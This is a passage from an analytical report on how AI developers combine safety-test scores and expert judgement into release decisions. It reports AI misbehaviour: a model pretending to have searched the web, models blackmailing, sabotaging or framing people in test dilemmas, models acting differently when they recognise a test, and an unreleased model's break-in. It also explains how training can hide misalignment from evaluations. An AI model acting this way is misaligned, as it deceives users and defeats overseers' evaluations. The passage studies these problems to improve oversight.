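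OpenAI researchers have since built tests from real conversations. In work published in December 2025, they took past conversations with identifying details removed, had a new model rewrite the final reply, and checked the new replies for misconduct. They found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. A developer can count the same behaviour after release and find out within weeks whether the test predicted it. Learning weights is therefore most promising for propensity tests, at least where the misconduct is common and fairly minor. Ordinary conversations contain too few attempts at mass murder for this method to work for catastrophic misuse.

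Data on serious misuse are scarcer and harder to interpret. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. The number of known cases depends on what a model can do, how many people use it and how hard the company looks for abuse. A developer with poor monitoring would record few incidents, so its models would look safe. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so two developers' counts may not cover the same kinds of misuse.

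### Release decisions distort the data

When a developer holds back a model, no one can observe what would have happened if it had been released. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.6 with harm across all models, and the developer releases only the half with the lower scores. Among the released models, the correlation falls to about 0.41, so the test looks less useful than it is.

Regression can still estimate the weights from released models alone if the developer based its release decisions only on the scores and harm rises linearly with them, because the slope is then the same for released models as for all models. Neither condition is likely to hold. Developers also use evidence outside the scores, and harm may rise suddenly above some level of ability that no released model has reached.

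Safeguards distort the data even more. Suppose that, without safeguards, 10% of models with high scores on a dangerous-capability test and 1% of those with low scores would cause measurable harm. The developer puts strong safeguards on the high-scoring models, which prevent 95% of that harm, and none on the others. The recorded rates are then 0.5% for high scores and 1% for low scores. A regression on these records would give the test score a weight with the wrong sign, as if a high score made a model safer.

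This has happened in medicine. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment had worked. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have sent patients with asthma home.

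Adding the strength of the safeguards to the regression helps only if similar models have had different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are close to such a pair, but only vetted users have access to Mythos 5.1, so a difference in misuse could come from the users rather than the safeguards. A more useful outcome might be the number of harmful requests that a model would have answered correctly if the filters had not stopped it. A developer can count those for every model it releases, even if no one is harmed.

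### Why the plain average is hard to beat in economics

Economic forecasters don't have these problems, because the true figures for growth and inflation come out every quarter. Central banks and others have long combined forecasts of these figures, but weights estimated from past results often do worse than a plain average. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, 2009) attributes it to errors in estimating the weights.

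Take two unbiased forecasts and give the first a weight of w and the second 1 − w. If the best weight is w*, the average squared error of the combination is

V* + D(w − w*)²

where V* is the error with the best weight and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights add D(0.5 − w*)² to the error. Weights estimated from n past forecasts are also wrong, and add about V*/n.

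Suppose the two forecasts make unrelated errors, and the second forecaster's squared errors are 50% larger on average. If the first forecaster's average squared error is 1, then w* is 0.6, V* is 0.6 and D is 2.5. Equal weights add 0.025 to the average squared error, and estimated weights add less than that only after 24 forecasts. With quarterly data, that takes six years, even though one forecaster is clearly better. With ten forecasters there are nine weights to estimate, and the penalty for estimating them is about 9V*/n.

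Smith and Wallis also supported the common advice to ignore correlations between forecasters' errors when estimating weights, because those correlations are hard to estimate too. In *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), Gerda Claeskens and colleagues showed that estimating the weights can bias the combination even when every individual forecast is unbiased, and that supposedly optimal weights need not beat the plain average or even the individual forecasts.

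Equal-weight averages do well in economics because the forecasters predict the same number in the same units and tend to be about equally good. Safety tests vary more in quality. A saturated quiz, for example, is much less informative than a sound trial with novices, so equal weights would add more error than they do in economics. Estimated weights would be even worse, because there are almost no catastrophes to estimate them from. The economic evidence supports fixing the weights in advance, but not making them equal when experts have good reason to think one test is much better.

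### Rounded weights for bail decisions

Jongbin Jung and colleagues tested a compromise between learned and fixed weights in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (2020). Their method picks a few useful predictors, estimates their weights by regression, then scales and rounds them to small whole numbers. If the estimates were 0.62, 0.27 and 0.05, for example, scaling them so that the largest is 3 and then rounding would give 3, 1 and 0.

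They used it to predict which defendants would miss their court dates if judges released them before trial. A rule that used only the defendant's age and record of missed court dates did about as well as complex machine learning that used all the available information. Simple rules also came close to complex models across 22 datasets from different fields.

Bail data lack outcomes for detained defendants, just as AI release data lack outcomes for models that were held back. Jung and colleagues estimated what detained defendants would have done from the behaviour of similar defendants whom judges had released, and checked how much unrecorded differences between the two groups could change the estimates. This is feasible with a very large number of cases in which judges treated similar people differently, but AI developers have neither that many release decisions nor similar models that were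 treated differently. They also can't assume that models will stay as similar from year to year as defendants do.

Rounding the weights is still useful to developers. If whole-number weights lose little accuracy, a developer doesn't have to justify giving the trial with novices a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.55. It only needs enough evidence to decide whether to count the trial once or three times, and evidence about which steps novices fail could plausibly show which.

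### Skin-allergy tests without animals

Chemical safety is a closer match, since regulators there combine several laboratory tests, each covering part of a harmful process. Guideline 497 of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), first adopted in 2021, describes ways to decide whether a chemical causes skin allergy without testing it on animals. It contains two kinds of fixed rules, and a 2025 update added a statistical model whose parameters were learned from data on several hundred chemicals.

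The simplest rule uses three tests, which measure whether the chemical binds to proteins, whether it activates skin cells, and whether it activates certain immune cells. If two tests give the same result, the rule uses that result. A result too close to a test's cut-off counts as borderline, and the rule's outcome may then be inconclusive.

The other fixed approach adds up points. The protein test and the immune-cell test earn up to 3 points each, and a computer prediction from the chemical's structure earns 1. A total of 0 or 1 means the chemical is not classified as causing allergy, 2 to 5 means it is, and 6 or 7 puts it in the strongest category.

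The two rules can classify a chemical differently when its results resemble model B's. If it has the strongest possible result on the immune-cell test and is clearly negative on everything else, the two-out-of-three rule clears it, but the points rule gives it 3 points and classifies it as a cause of allergy.

The OECD could compare both rules with results in people. The two-out-of-three rule caught about 89% of the chemicals that cause allergy in humans and cleared about 88% of those that don't. The points rule caught about 93% but cleared only about 44%. Which rule is better depends on how serious it is to miss a chemical that causes allergy compared with wrongly flagging one that doesn't. The comparison included only about ten chemicals that don't cause allergy, so the 88% and 44% figures are very uncertain.

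The older test on mice caught about 94% of harmful substances and cleared about 22% of harmless ones. Scientists had used it as the reference for decades, and anyone who learned weights to predict its results would also have learned its false alarms. AI developers that learn weights from novice trials or expert ratings likewise risk learning the errors in those measures, and they have no equivalent of the human data that revealed the mouse test's errors.

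Simple rules worked for skin allergy because scientists understood the main steps of the process, chose a test for each, and could check the combination against well over a hundred chemicals with known results. AI developers can do the first two in biology, where they know roughly which steps an attacker must complete. They could also check whether a rule predicts success in laboratory trials, but they would need far more trials than anyone has run.

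## Whether experts combine evidence better than a formula

A developer has almost no outcomes to learn weights from, so it mostly has to choose between weights fixed in advance and expert judgement. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas in well over a hundred studies, and the formulas usually did as well or better. None of these studies concerned AI releases, so how well their findings apply depends on how similar the tasks they studied are to release decisions.

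### The comparisons since 1928

In one of the earliest comparisons, in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected 21 facts about each of about 3,000 Illinois prisoners who had come up for parole. His formula was a count of the favourable facts. Prison psychiatrists, who also predicted which prisoners would break the terms of parole, were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. A developer worried about releasing an unsafe model would care more about predicting failure.

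Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with a formula. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. By 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which the experts did better, and Dawes notes that Goldberg soon disputed that result.

In the 1990s, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons of experts and formulas, on a wide range of subjects, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula almost always equalled or beat the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical synthesis of many studies, which put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly won 33% to 47% of the comparisons and experts clearly won 6% to 16%. The rest were close to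 ties. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did worse against them when the experts' evidence included an interview.

A later synthesis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners found a similar advantage for formulas, of 13% in its most rigorous comparisons.

By the lowest count, experts beat the formula in eight studies, or 6%. These studies came from different fields and had little in common, except that in most of them the experts had information the formula lacked. This fits Dawes's narrower 1979 claim that no study had shown experts to be better when they and the formula used the same codable information.

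A formula that only tied with experts would have the advantage that outsiders can check it. The many ties are usually counted in favor of formulas because formulas cost less than experts, but this matters little for release decisions, where a few weeks of expert time cost very little compared with a frontier model.

### Hiring and admissions

Hiring resembles release review in that someone has to combine tests, interviews and simulated tasks into one decision. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues combined 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. They matched the information available to the experts and the formula as closely as they could, and never let the formula use anything the experts couldn't see. The table gives the average correlations between predictions and outcomes.

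| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in job performance, and the experts' judgments for about 8%. These figures assume that an employer has enough data to estimate its weights well. Under the most pessimistic assumption about overfitting, the formulas no longer predicted better than the experts for two of the five outcomes, but they didn't predict worse for any.

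The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, though sometimes by very little. In one sample of 89 students from 1943, the correlation was 0.70 for the formula and 0.69 for the counsellors. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula. The faculty had a measure of achievement that the formula left out, and with so few students, chance could also explain much of the gap.

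Most of the formulas in these studies used weights estimated from outcomes, and a developer can't estimate weights that way. The most relevant evidence for a developer considering fixed weights comes from eight samples that compared experts with unit weights. The unit weights predicted the outcome better in all eight, with correlations averaging about 0.33, compared with about 0.23 for the experts. The samples are not fully independent, because some include the same people, measured on two different outcomes.

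### Where the experts lose accuracy

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease is an extreme example of the problem. Three pathologists coded nine features of each biopsy and rated its overall severity. All the patients later died, so Einhorn knew exactly how long each had survived. The coded features predicted survival, but the overall ratings did not. In some of the correlations, higher severity ratings even went with longer survival.

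Einhorn's study has two limits as a guide to release review. The pathologists rated severity rather than estimating how many months each patient would live, and by severity they may have meant something other than expected survival. Einhorn also needed the survival times to find the weights, so his result supports learned weights more directly than fixed ones.

Psychologists use the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, to separate the ways in which a judgement can go wrong. It compares two weighted sums of the same evidence, one that best predicts the outcome and one that best reproduces the expert's judgements. The correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcome is

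r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome. Rₛ is how consistently the expert applies their own weights. G is the correlation between the best weighted sum and the one that uses the expert's weights, so it is high if the expert's weights are good. C measures what the expert knows that neither sum captures, such as a broken leg.

Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.8 and G is 0.9. If the expert has no extra insight, so that C is zero, the expert's judgements correlate only 0.43 with the outcome, even though the weights are nearly right. To match the formula's 0.6, the expert would need a C of 0.35. Kuncel and colleagues cite research by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth in which C was typically zero or very small, so experts are more often wrong than right when they depart from their usual weights for a particular case.

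That is a serious problem for the argument that experts should be free to respond to each model's peculiarities. The problem is less serious if a model's peculiarities matter more than a job applicant's, but we can't determine from the studies whether they do.

### When intuition can be trusted

Some experts have very good intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman had spent decades studying errors of judgement. They expected to disagree about expertise but largely agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that good intuition requires surroundings regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, for the expert to learn those signs.

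Chess players meet both conditions, and so do nurses in newborn intensive care, who can sometimes spot an infection before a blood test detects it. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel sure of a judgement whether or not the conditions are met.

A release reviewer makes several kinds of judgement, and they differ a great deal on these conditions.

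| Judgement | Regularity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a trick will get past a filter | Fairly high for one version of the filter | Within minutes |
| How a new model will score on a planned test | Moderate, as each generation changes | Within weeks |
| Whether a model would help novices in a laboratory | Uncertain | After months, and rarely |
| Whether release will lead to a catastrophe | Unknown | Almost none |

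Someone who tries to break safeguards every day may have trustworthy intuitions about a filter but not about the chance of a catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein called this fractionated expertise, and noted that professionals often fail to notice where their skill ends. A panel could easily give too much weight to its best hacker's estimate of overall risk.

Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease himself. A release panel may instead prevent the harm it predicts. If it asks for strong safeguards and nothing bad happens, its members can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous.

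### Letting experts override a formula

A developer could start from a formula and let experts change its result when they see a good reason. The evidence on such overrides is mixed. In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust the computer's forecasts, for example because they knew of a coming promotion. In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, probably because staff based them on specific information, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

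Overrides have done worse in decisions about people. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that had introduced a job test and found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. In a 2009 meta-analysis of risk assessments for sexual offenders, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that professionals' overrides reduced the formula's accuracy in all three studies that allowed them.

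But experts vary widely around this average. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. Bail courts produce enough outcomes to identify those judges, but an AI developer has too few to identify the equivalent members of its safety panel.

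Letting people adjust a formula's output, even slightly, can make them more willing to use it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them slightly. People who were allowed to adjust the forecasts also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference to people's willingness to use the model.

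Requiring people to explain their changes also helps. In an experiment Paul Goodwin published in 2000, some participants had to request any change to a statistical forecast and give a reason for it. They made fewer unnecessary changes than participants who could simply type in a new number. For a safety panel, written reasons would also leave a record that outsiders could later compare with what happened.

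Another option is to let experts hold a model that the formula would release, but not release one that it would hold. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the formula catches 18 of them but needlessly holds 12% of the safe ones. If the experts catch one of the two dangerous models that the formula missed, but also hold 5% of the safe models that it passed, they prevent one wrongful release and add about 43 needless holds. Their review is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful release is more than about 43 times as bad as a needless hold.

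### Two readings of Anthropic's threshold

A 2026 dispute about Anthropic is a rare case in which two groups of experts judged much the same evidence. The dispute was over whether AI had helped to double the company's rate of progress, which would cross its automated-research threshold.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in a May review, which concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk (METR, 2026). METR noted that, with most of its tests saturated, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its February judgement on the threshold. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and framing, and to its reliance on people's estimates of their own productivity, which earlier METR research had found unreliable. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially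 before fully automating it.

In its August report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed and put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

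METR read the private report and, between 12 August and 29 October, received internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. In its November review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Even so, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

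The two positions were therefore closer than they sounded. If both sides had estimated the acceleration at 1.97, with a typical error of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. One side could accurately write "probably not crossed" and the other "plausibly crossed" from that same estimate. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, so it would have counted the estimate as crossing the threshold.

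By October the evidence for a doubling was stronger. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

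A formula would not have settled the matter, because someone still had to choose an assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks were. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. If Anthropic had chosen an assumption before seeing the scores, it would at least have had a single figure to compare with 2.

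Other informed readers reached different conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic had estimated 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment.

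On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a new filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that the new filing and the system card can both be right, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

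The November announcement doesn't prove that the August judgement was wrong. By November, Anthropic had three more months of evidence, and it relied on the part of the definition that covers expected progress. Outsiders can't check those expectations, because Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

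The case shows that experts with very similar estimates can describe them in ways that lead readers to different conclusions, and that outside reviewers can expose this if they see the private figures. It can't show whether expert judgement is accurate, because nobody knows the true acceleration. The two judgements also weren't independent, since METR had read Anthropic's argument and used its data.

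One case also can't show how often reviewers agree. To measure that, a developer could give two panels the evidence on 20 past models and ask them to decide independently whether each model had crossed a threshold. If each panel answered "not crossed" 90% of the time, the two would agree on about 82% of cases by chance, so agreement on 16 of the 20 (80%) would be no better than that. The set would therefore have to include plenty of close calls like this case.

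### How far the studies apply to release review

Supporters of expert review can reply that most of these studies gave the experts and the formulas the same coded information and compared their predictions of common outcomes, such as grades or relapse. Release reviewers can read transcripts, question the people who ran a test and request another test, and the outcome they worry about has never happened.

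The point about information is only partly right. In many of the studies in the hiring meta-analysis, the experts had more information about the applicants than the formula used, and still predicted less accurately. But this extra information is often just an impression from an interview, and a transcript like the one in which Astra exploited unknown flaws is much stronger evidence. A developer could include some of this evidence in the formula by having experts turn it into ratings, as Einhorn's pathologists did with biopsies. For example, Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 had few new ideas could become a score from 0 to 4 for originality. However, experts can only rate what they have thought to ask about.

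The rarity of catastrophes is a better reason for doubt, but it affects both methods, because without outcomes experts can't learn from experience and a formula's weights can't be fitted to data. Specialists in the field were among the forecasters who greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish Active Site's laboratory tasks. No study has compared how well experts and a preset sum predict catastrophic harm, so the results from hiring and medicine are indirect evidence about a much harder problem.

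AI also changes faster than most jobs. Kuncel and colleagues consider the objection that experts can adapt to new circumstances while a formula can't. They reply that they know of no evidence that this happens in hiring, where the main parts of a manager's job have stayed much the same for decades. That doesn't carry over to AI, where a test can become useless within a year. They add that weighted sums keep most of their accuracy when the true weights change, unless a weight changes sign. This argument is also weaker for AI, because a saturated test no longer measures anything, whatever its weight. Their third reply is that if circumstances did change, experts could revise the weights and still use the formula to combine the evidence. This still works for AI, provided that the experts revise the weights before they see how a new model scored.

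Developers could also compare the safety panel directly with a formula, using outcomes they can observe. Before each novice trial or outside attempt to break a model's safeguards, the panel would record its prediction, and so would someone using a preset weighted sum of the earlier test results. After a few dozen predictions, the developer would know which method had done better on those tasks and whether the panel's departures from the sum had helped.

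## How each method holds up when developers and models know the test

An AI developer chooses many of the safety tests for its model, unlike the graduate students in Dawes's studies, who did not write their own admissions tests. The developer also trains the model and earns money if the test results allow a release. A test that predicts danger well when nobody is trying to influence its results may predict badly once a release depends on them.

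### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A developer who knows the weights in a weighted sum has an incentive to work on whichever test lowers the total with the least effort. Lowering the score on test i by one standard deviation lowers the total by its weight, wᵢ. If this takes effort kᵢ, the easiest way to pass is to work on the test with the highest wᵢ/kᵢ, whether or not that makes the model safer. Model A, with an average of 1.0 against a cut-off of 0.9, would pass if its developer lowered its score on knowledge questions from 1 to 0.5. Training it to refuse questions in that format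 might be enough, even if an attacker could still get the answers by asking differently. Counting refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI does, prevents this particular method from working.

Unequal weights change how much a developer must alter a test score for a model to pass. With weights of 0.1 for the knowledge questions and 0.6 for the novice trial, the developer would have to lower model A's knowledge score by one standard deviation. A developer setting weights should therefore give tests that are easy to influence less weight than their past correlation with harm suggests. A veto based on the novice trial is harder to get round, because better results on other tests don't help.

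Learned weights go out of date when training changes how scores relate to danger. Suppose a score is the sum of a model's true tendency to misbehave and a random error, each with a variance of 1. The best weight for predicting the tendency from the score is then 1/2. Now suppose developers start training against the test, which shifts scores by amounts unrelated to the tendency, with a variance of 2. The variance of the scores rises from 2 to 4, and the best weight falls to 1/4. If every developer trained until its model just passed, all models would get the same score, and no weight could make that score predict which models are more likely to misbehave.

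Expert reviewers can discount a test they know the developer trained on, but they can also discount one because its result is inconvenient. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to read the results for a dangerous model, and each has an independent 30% chance of supporting release. A panel that chose one reading beforehand would release the model 30% of the time. A panel that looked for any reading that supported release would find one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Real readings overlap, so the 83% figure would be lower in practice. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to examine unwelcome evidence more critically.

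### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens when a developer trains a model on cases that resemble a test. The test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the misconduct. This reduced the misconduct rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about the ethics reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much training data reduced it to about 1%. But training on such cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder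 to detect without reducing it much.

Training worked better with conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. With 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million, the model did as well on the original test and better on an audit covering a wider range of behaviour.

Two models could therefore both score about 1% on the dilemmas while one behaved considerably better elsewhere. No weight on that score could distinguish the two models, but an expert who knew how each was trained could. A fixed formula could use the same knowledge if the developer decided beforehand to give a test zero weight after training a model on similar cases.

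Anthropic saw a similar pattern in models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas of this kind, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

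### Test questions in the training data

A developer can also train on a test by accident, because published questions can end up in the enormous amounts of text that models learn from. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was long a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions.

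If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and can solve half of the rest, it will score 65% instead of 50%. On a dangerous-capability test, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is and could cause a needless hold. Contamination is a more serious problem for propensity tests, because a model that has memorised the expected behaviour looks safer than it is, which could lead to a wrongful release.

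### Models that recognise a test

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even one they have never seen. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes the two models' similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

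Recognising a test distorts the results only if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI which showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests and treats the rest as real, its measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

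To see why weights can't fix this, write each score as

xᵢ = d + b + eᵢ

where d is how dangerous the model really is, b is the effect of knowing that it is in a test, and eᵢ is an error specific to test i. With weights that add up to 1, the weighted sum is

d + b + (w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ)

Averaging many tests shrinks only the last part and leaves b in full, whatever the weights are. Weights that added up to zero would remove b, but also d. A veto doesn't remove b either, since the highest score also includes it.

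Models differ in how well they recognise tests, so b varies between them, and the developer doesn't know its size for a new model. If b were the same for every model, the developer could correct for it by moving the cut-off, and a regression on real outcomes would make that correction automatically through its constant term.

Expert reviewers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests without writing this down. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The warning is relevant to the test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, where Astra never overstepped. Tests built from real conversations should be harder to recognise, but they include few high-stakes situations.

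### Held-out tests and outside testers

Tests kept out of training can guard against training on the test, but they should differ in kind from the training material, as the audits did. New questions of the same kind aren't enough. In the experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, the training dilemmas were similar to those in the test but not the same, yet the test score improved far more than behaviour in general.

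Even a well-designed held-out test becomes less reliable if the developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, each of which would misbehave in 10% of cases, and tests each version on 100 scenarios. By chance alone, the best-scoring version would typically misbehave in only about 5 of its 100 scenarios. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, the test has in effect become part of training. The developer needs a separate test, used only once, after choosing the version to release.

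Outside assessors can choose tests that the developer doesn't know about, but the developer still influences their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wants outside assessors to follow. One principle is that developers should have time to fix problems before the findings are published. This protects users if the repair works, but a narrow repair could remove the symptom and leave the cause, so the assessor should test the repaired model on different cases.

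Voluntary testing also depends on the developer's consent. Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents and running its own evaluations. These powers make outside testing less dependent on a company's consent, but having more testers can't settle what counts as harmful or safe enough.

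### Registering rules and publishing reasons

Pre-registration means recording a decision rule before seeing the results. It is common in medicine, where researchers could otherwise search through many outcomes for one that made a treatment look good. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

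An AI developer could register its tests, weights, groupings and cut-offs in advance, which would stop it from choosing whichever interpretation of the results allows release. But a developer that knows the rule can also train its models to satisfy it. The best compromise is probably to publish the weights and cut-offs while an outside body keeps the questions secret. The developer would know, for example, that deception counts for a fifth of the total, but not which situations the outside body would use to measure it.

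No registered rule can anticipate everything, so the developer should be able to depart from it if it publishes its reasons. Martino Lena proposes that regulators maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements. Developers would record their decision at each point, making it easier to compare companies and see when one changes its position. One of her examples is OpenAI's treatment of refusals, which reflects a preference for overestimating a model's abilities over missing one. The system card does not distinguish this value judgement from a technical choice.

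Published reasons can still be bad, since a skilled writer can justify almost any decision. Reasons are most useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, an outsider with access to the records can check the statement "We discounted the trial because six participants had laboratory training."

### Assessors inside the developer

Records are of little use to outsiders who can't see them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work inside the company.

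| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |

These assessors can look for problems that a final score doesn't show. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to relevant training data and to models from different stages of training, so it could check whether training material resembled the tests. It will also look for subversion by the models while OpenAI's staff use them for their own work, which gives some evidence about behaviour outside tests. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and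 monitors may have missed.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* limit what the public will learn. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access, and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is an important gap because an unreleased model carried out the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, the board's safety committee will get the full findings, and Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

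*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual restriction on Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

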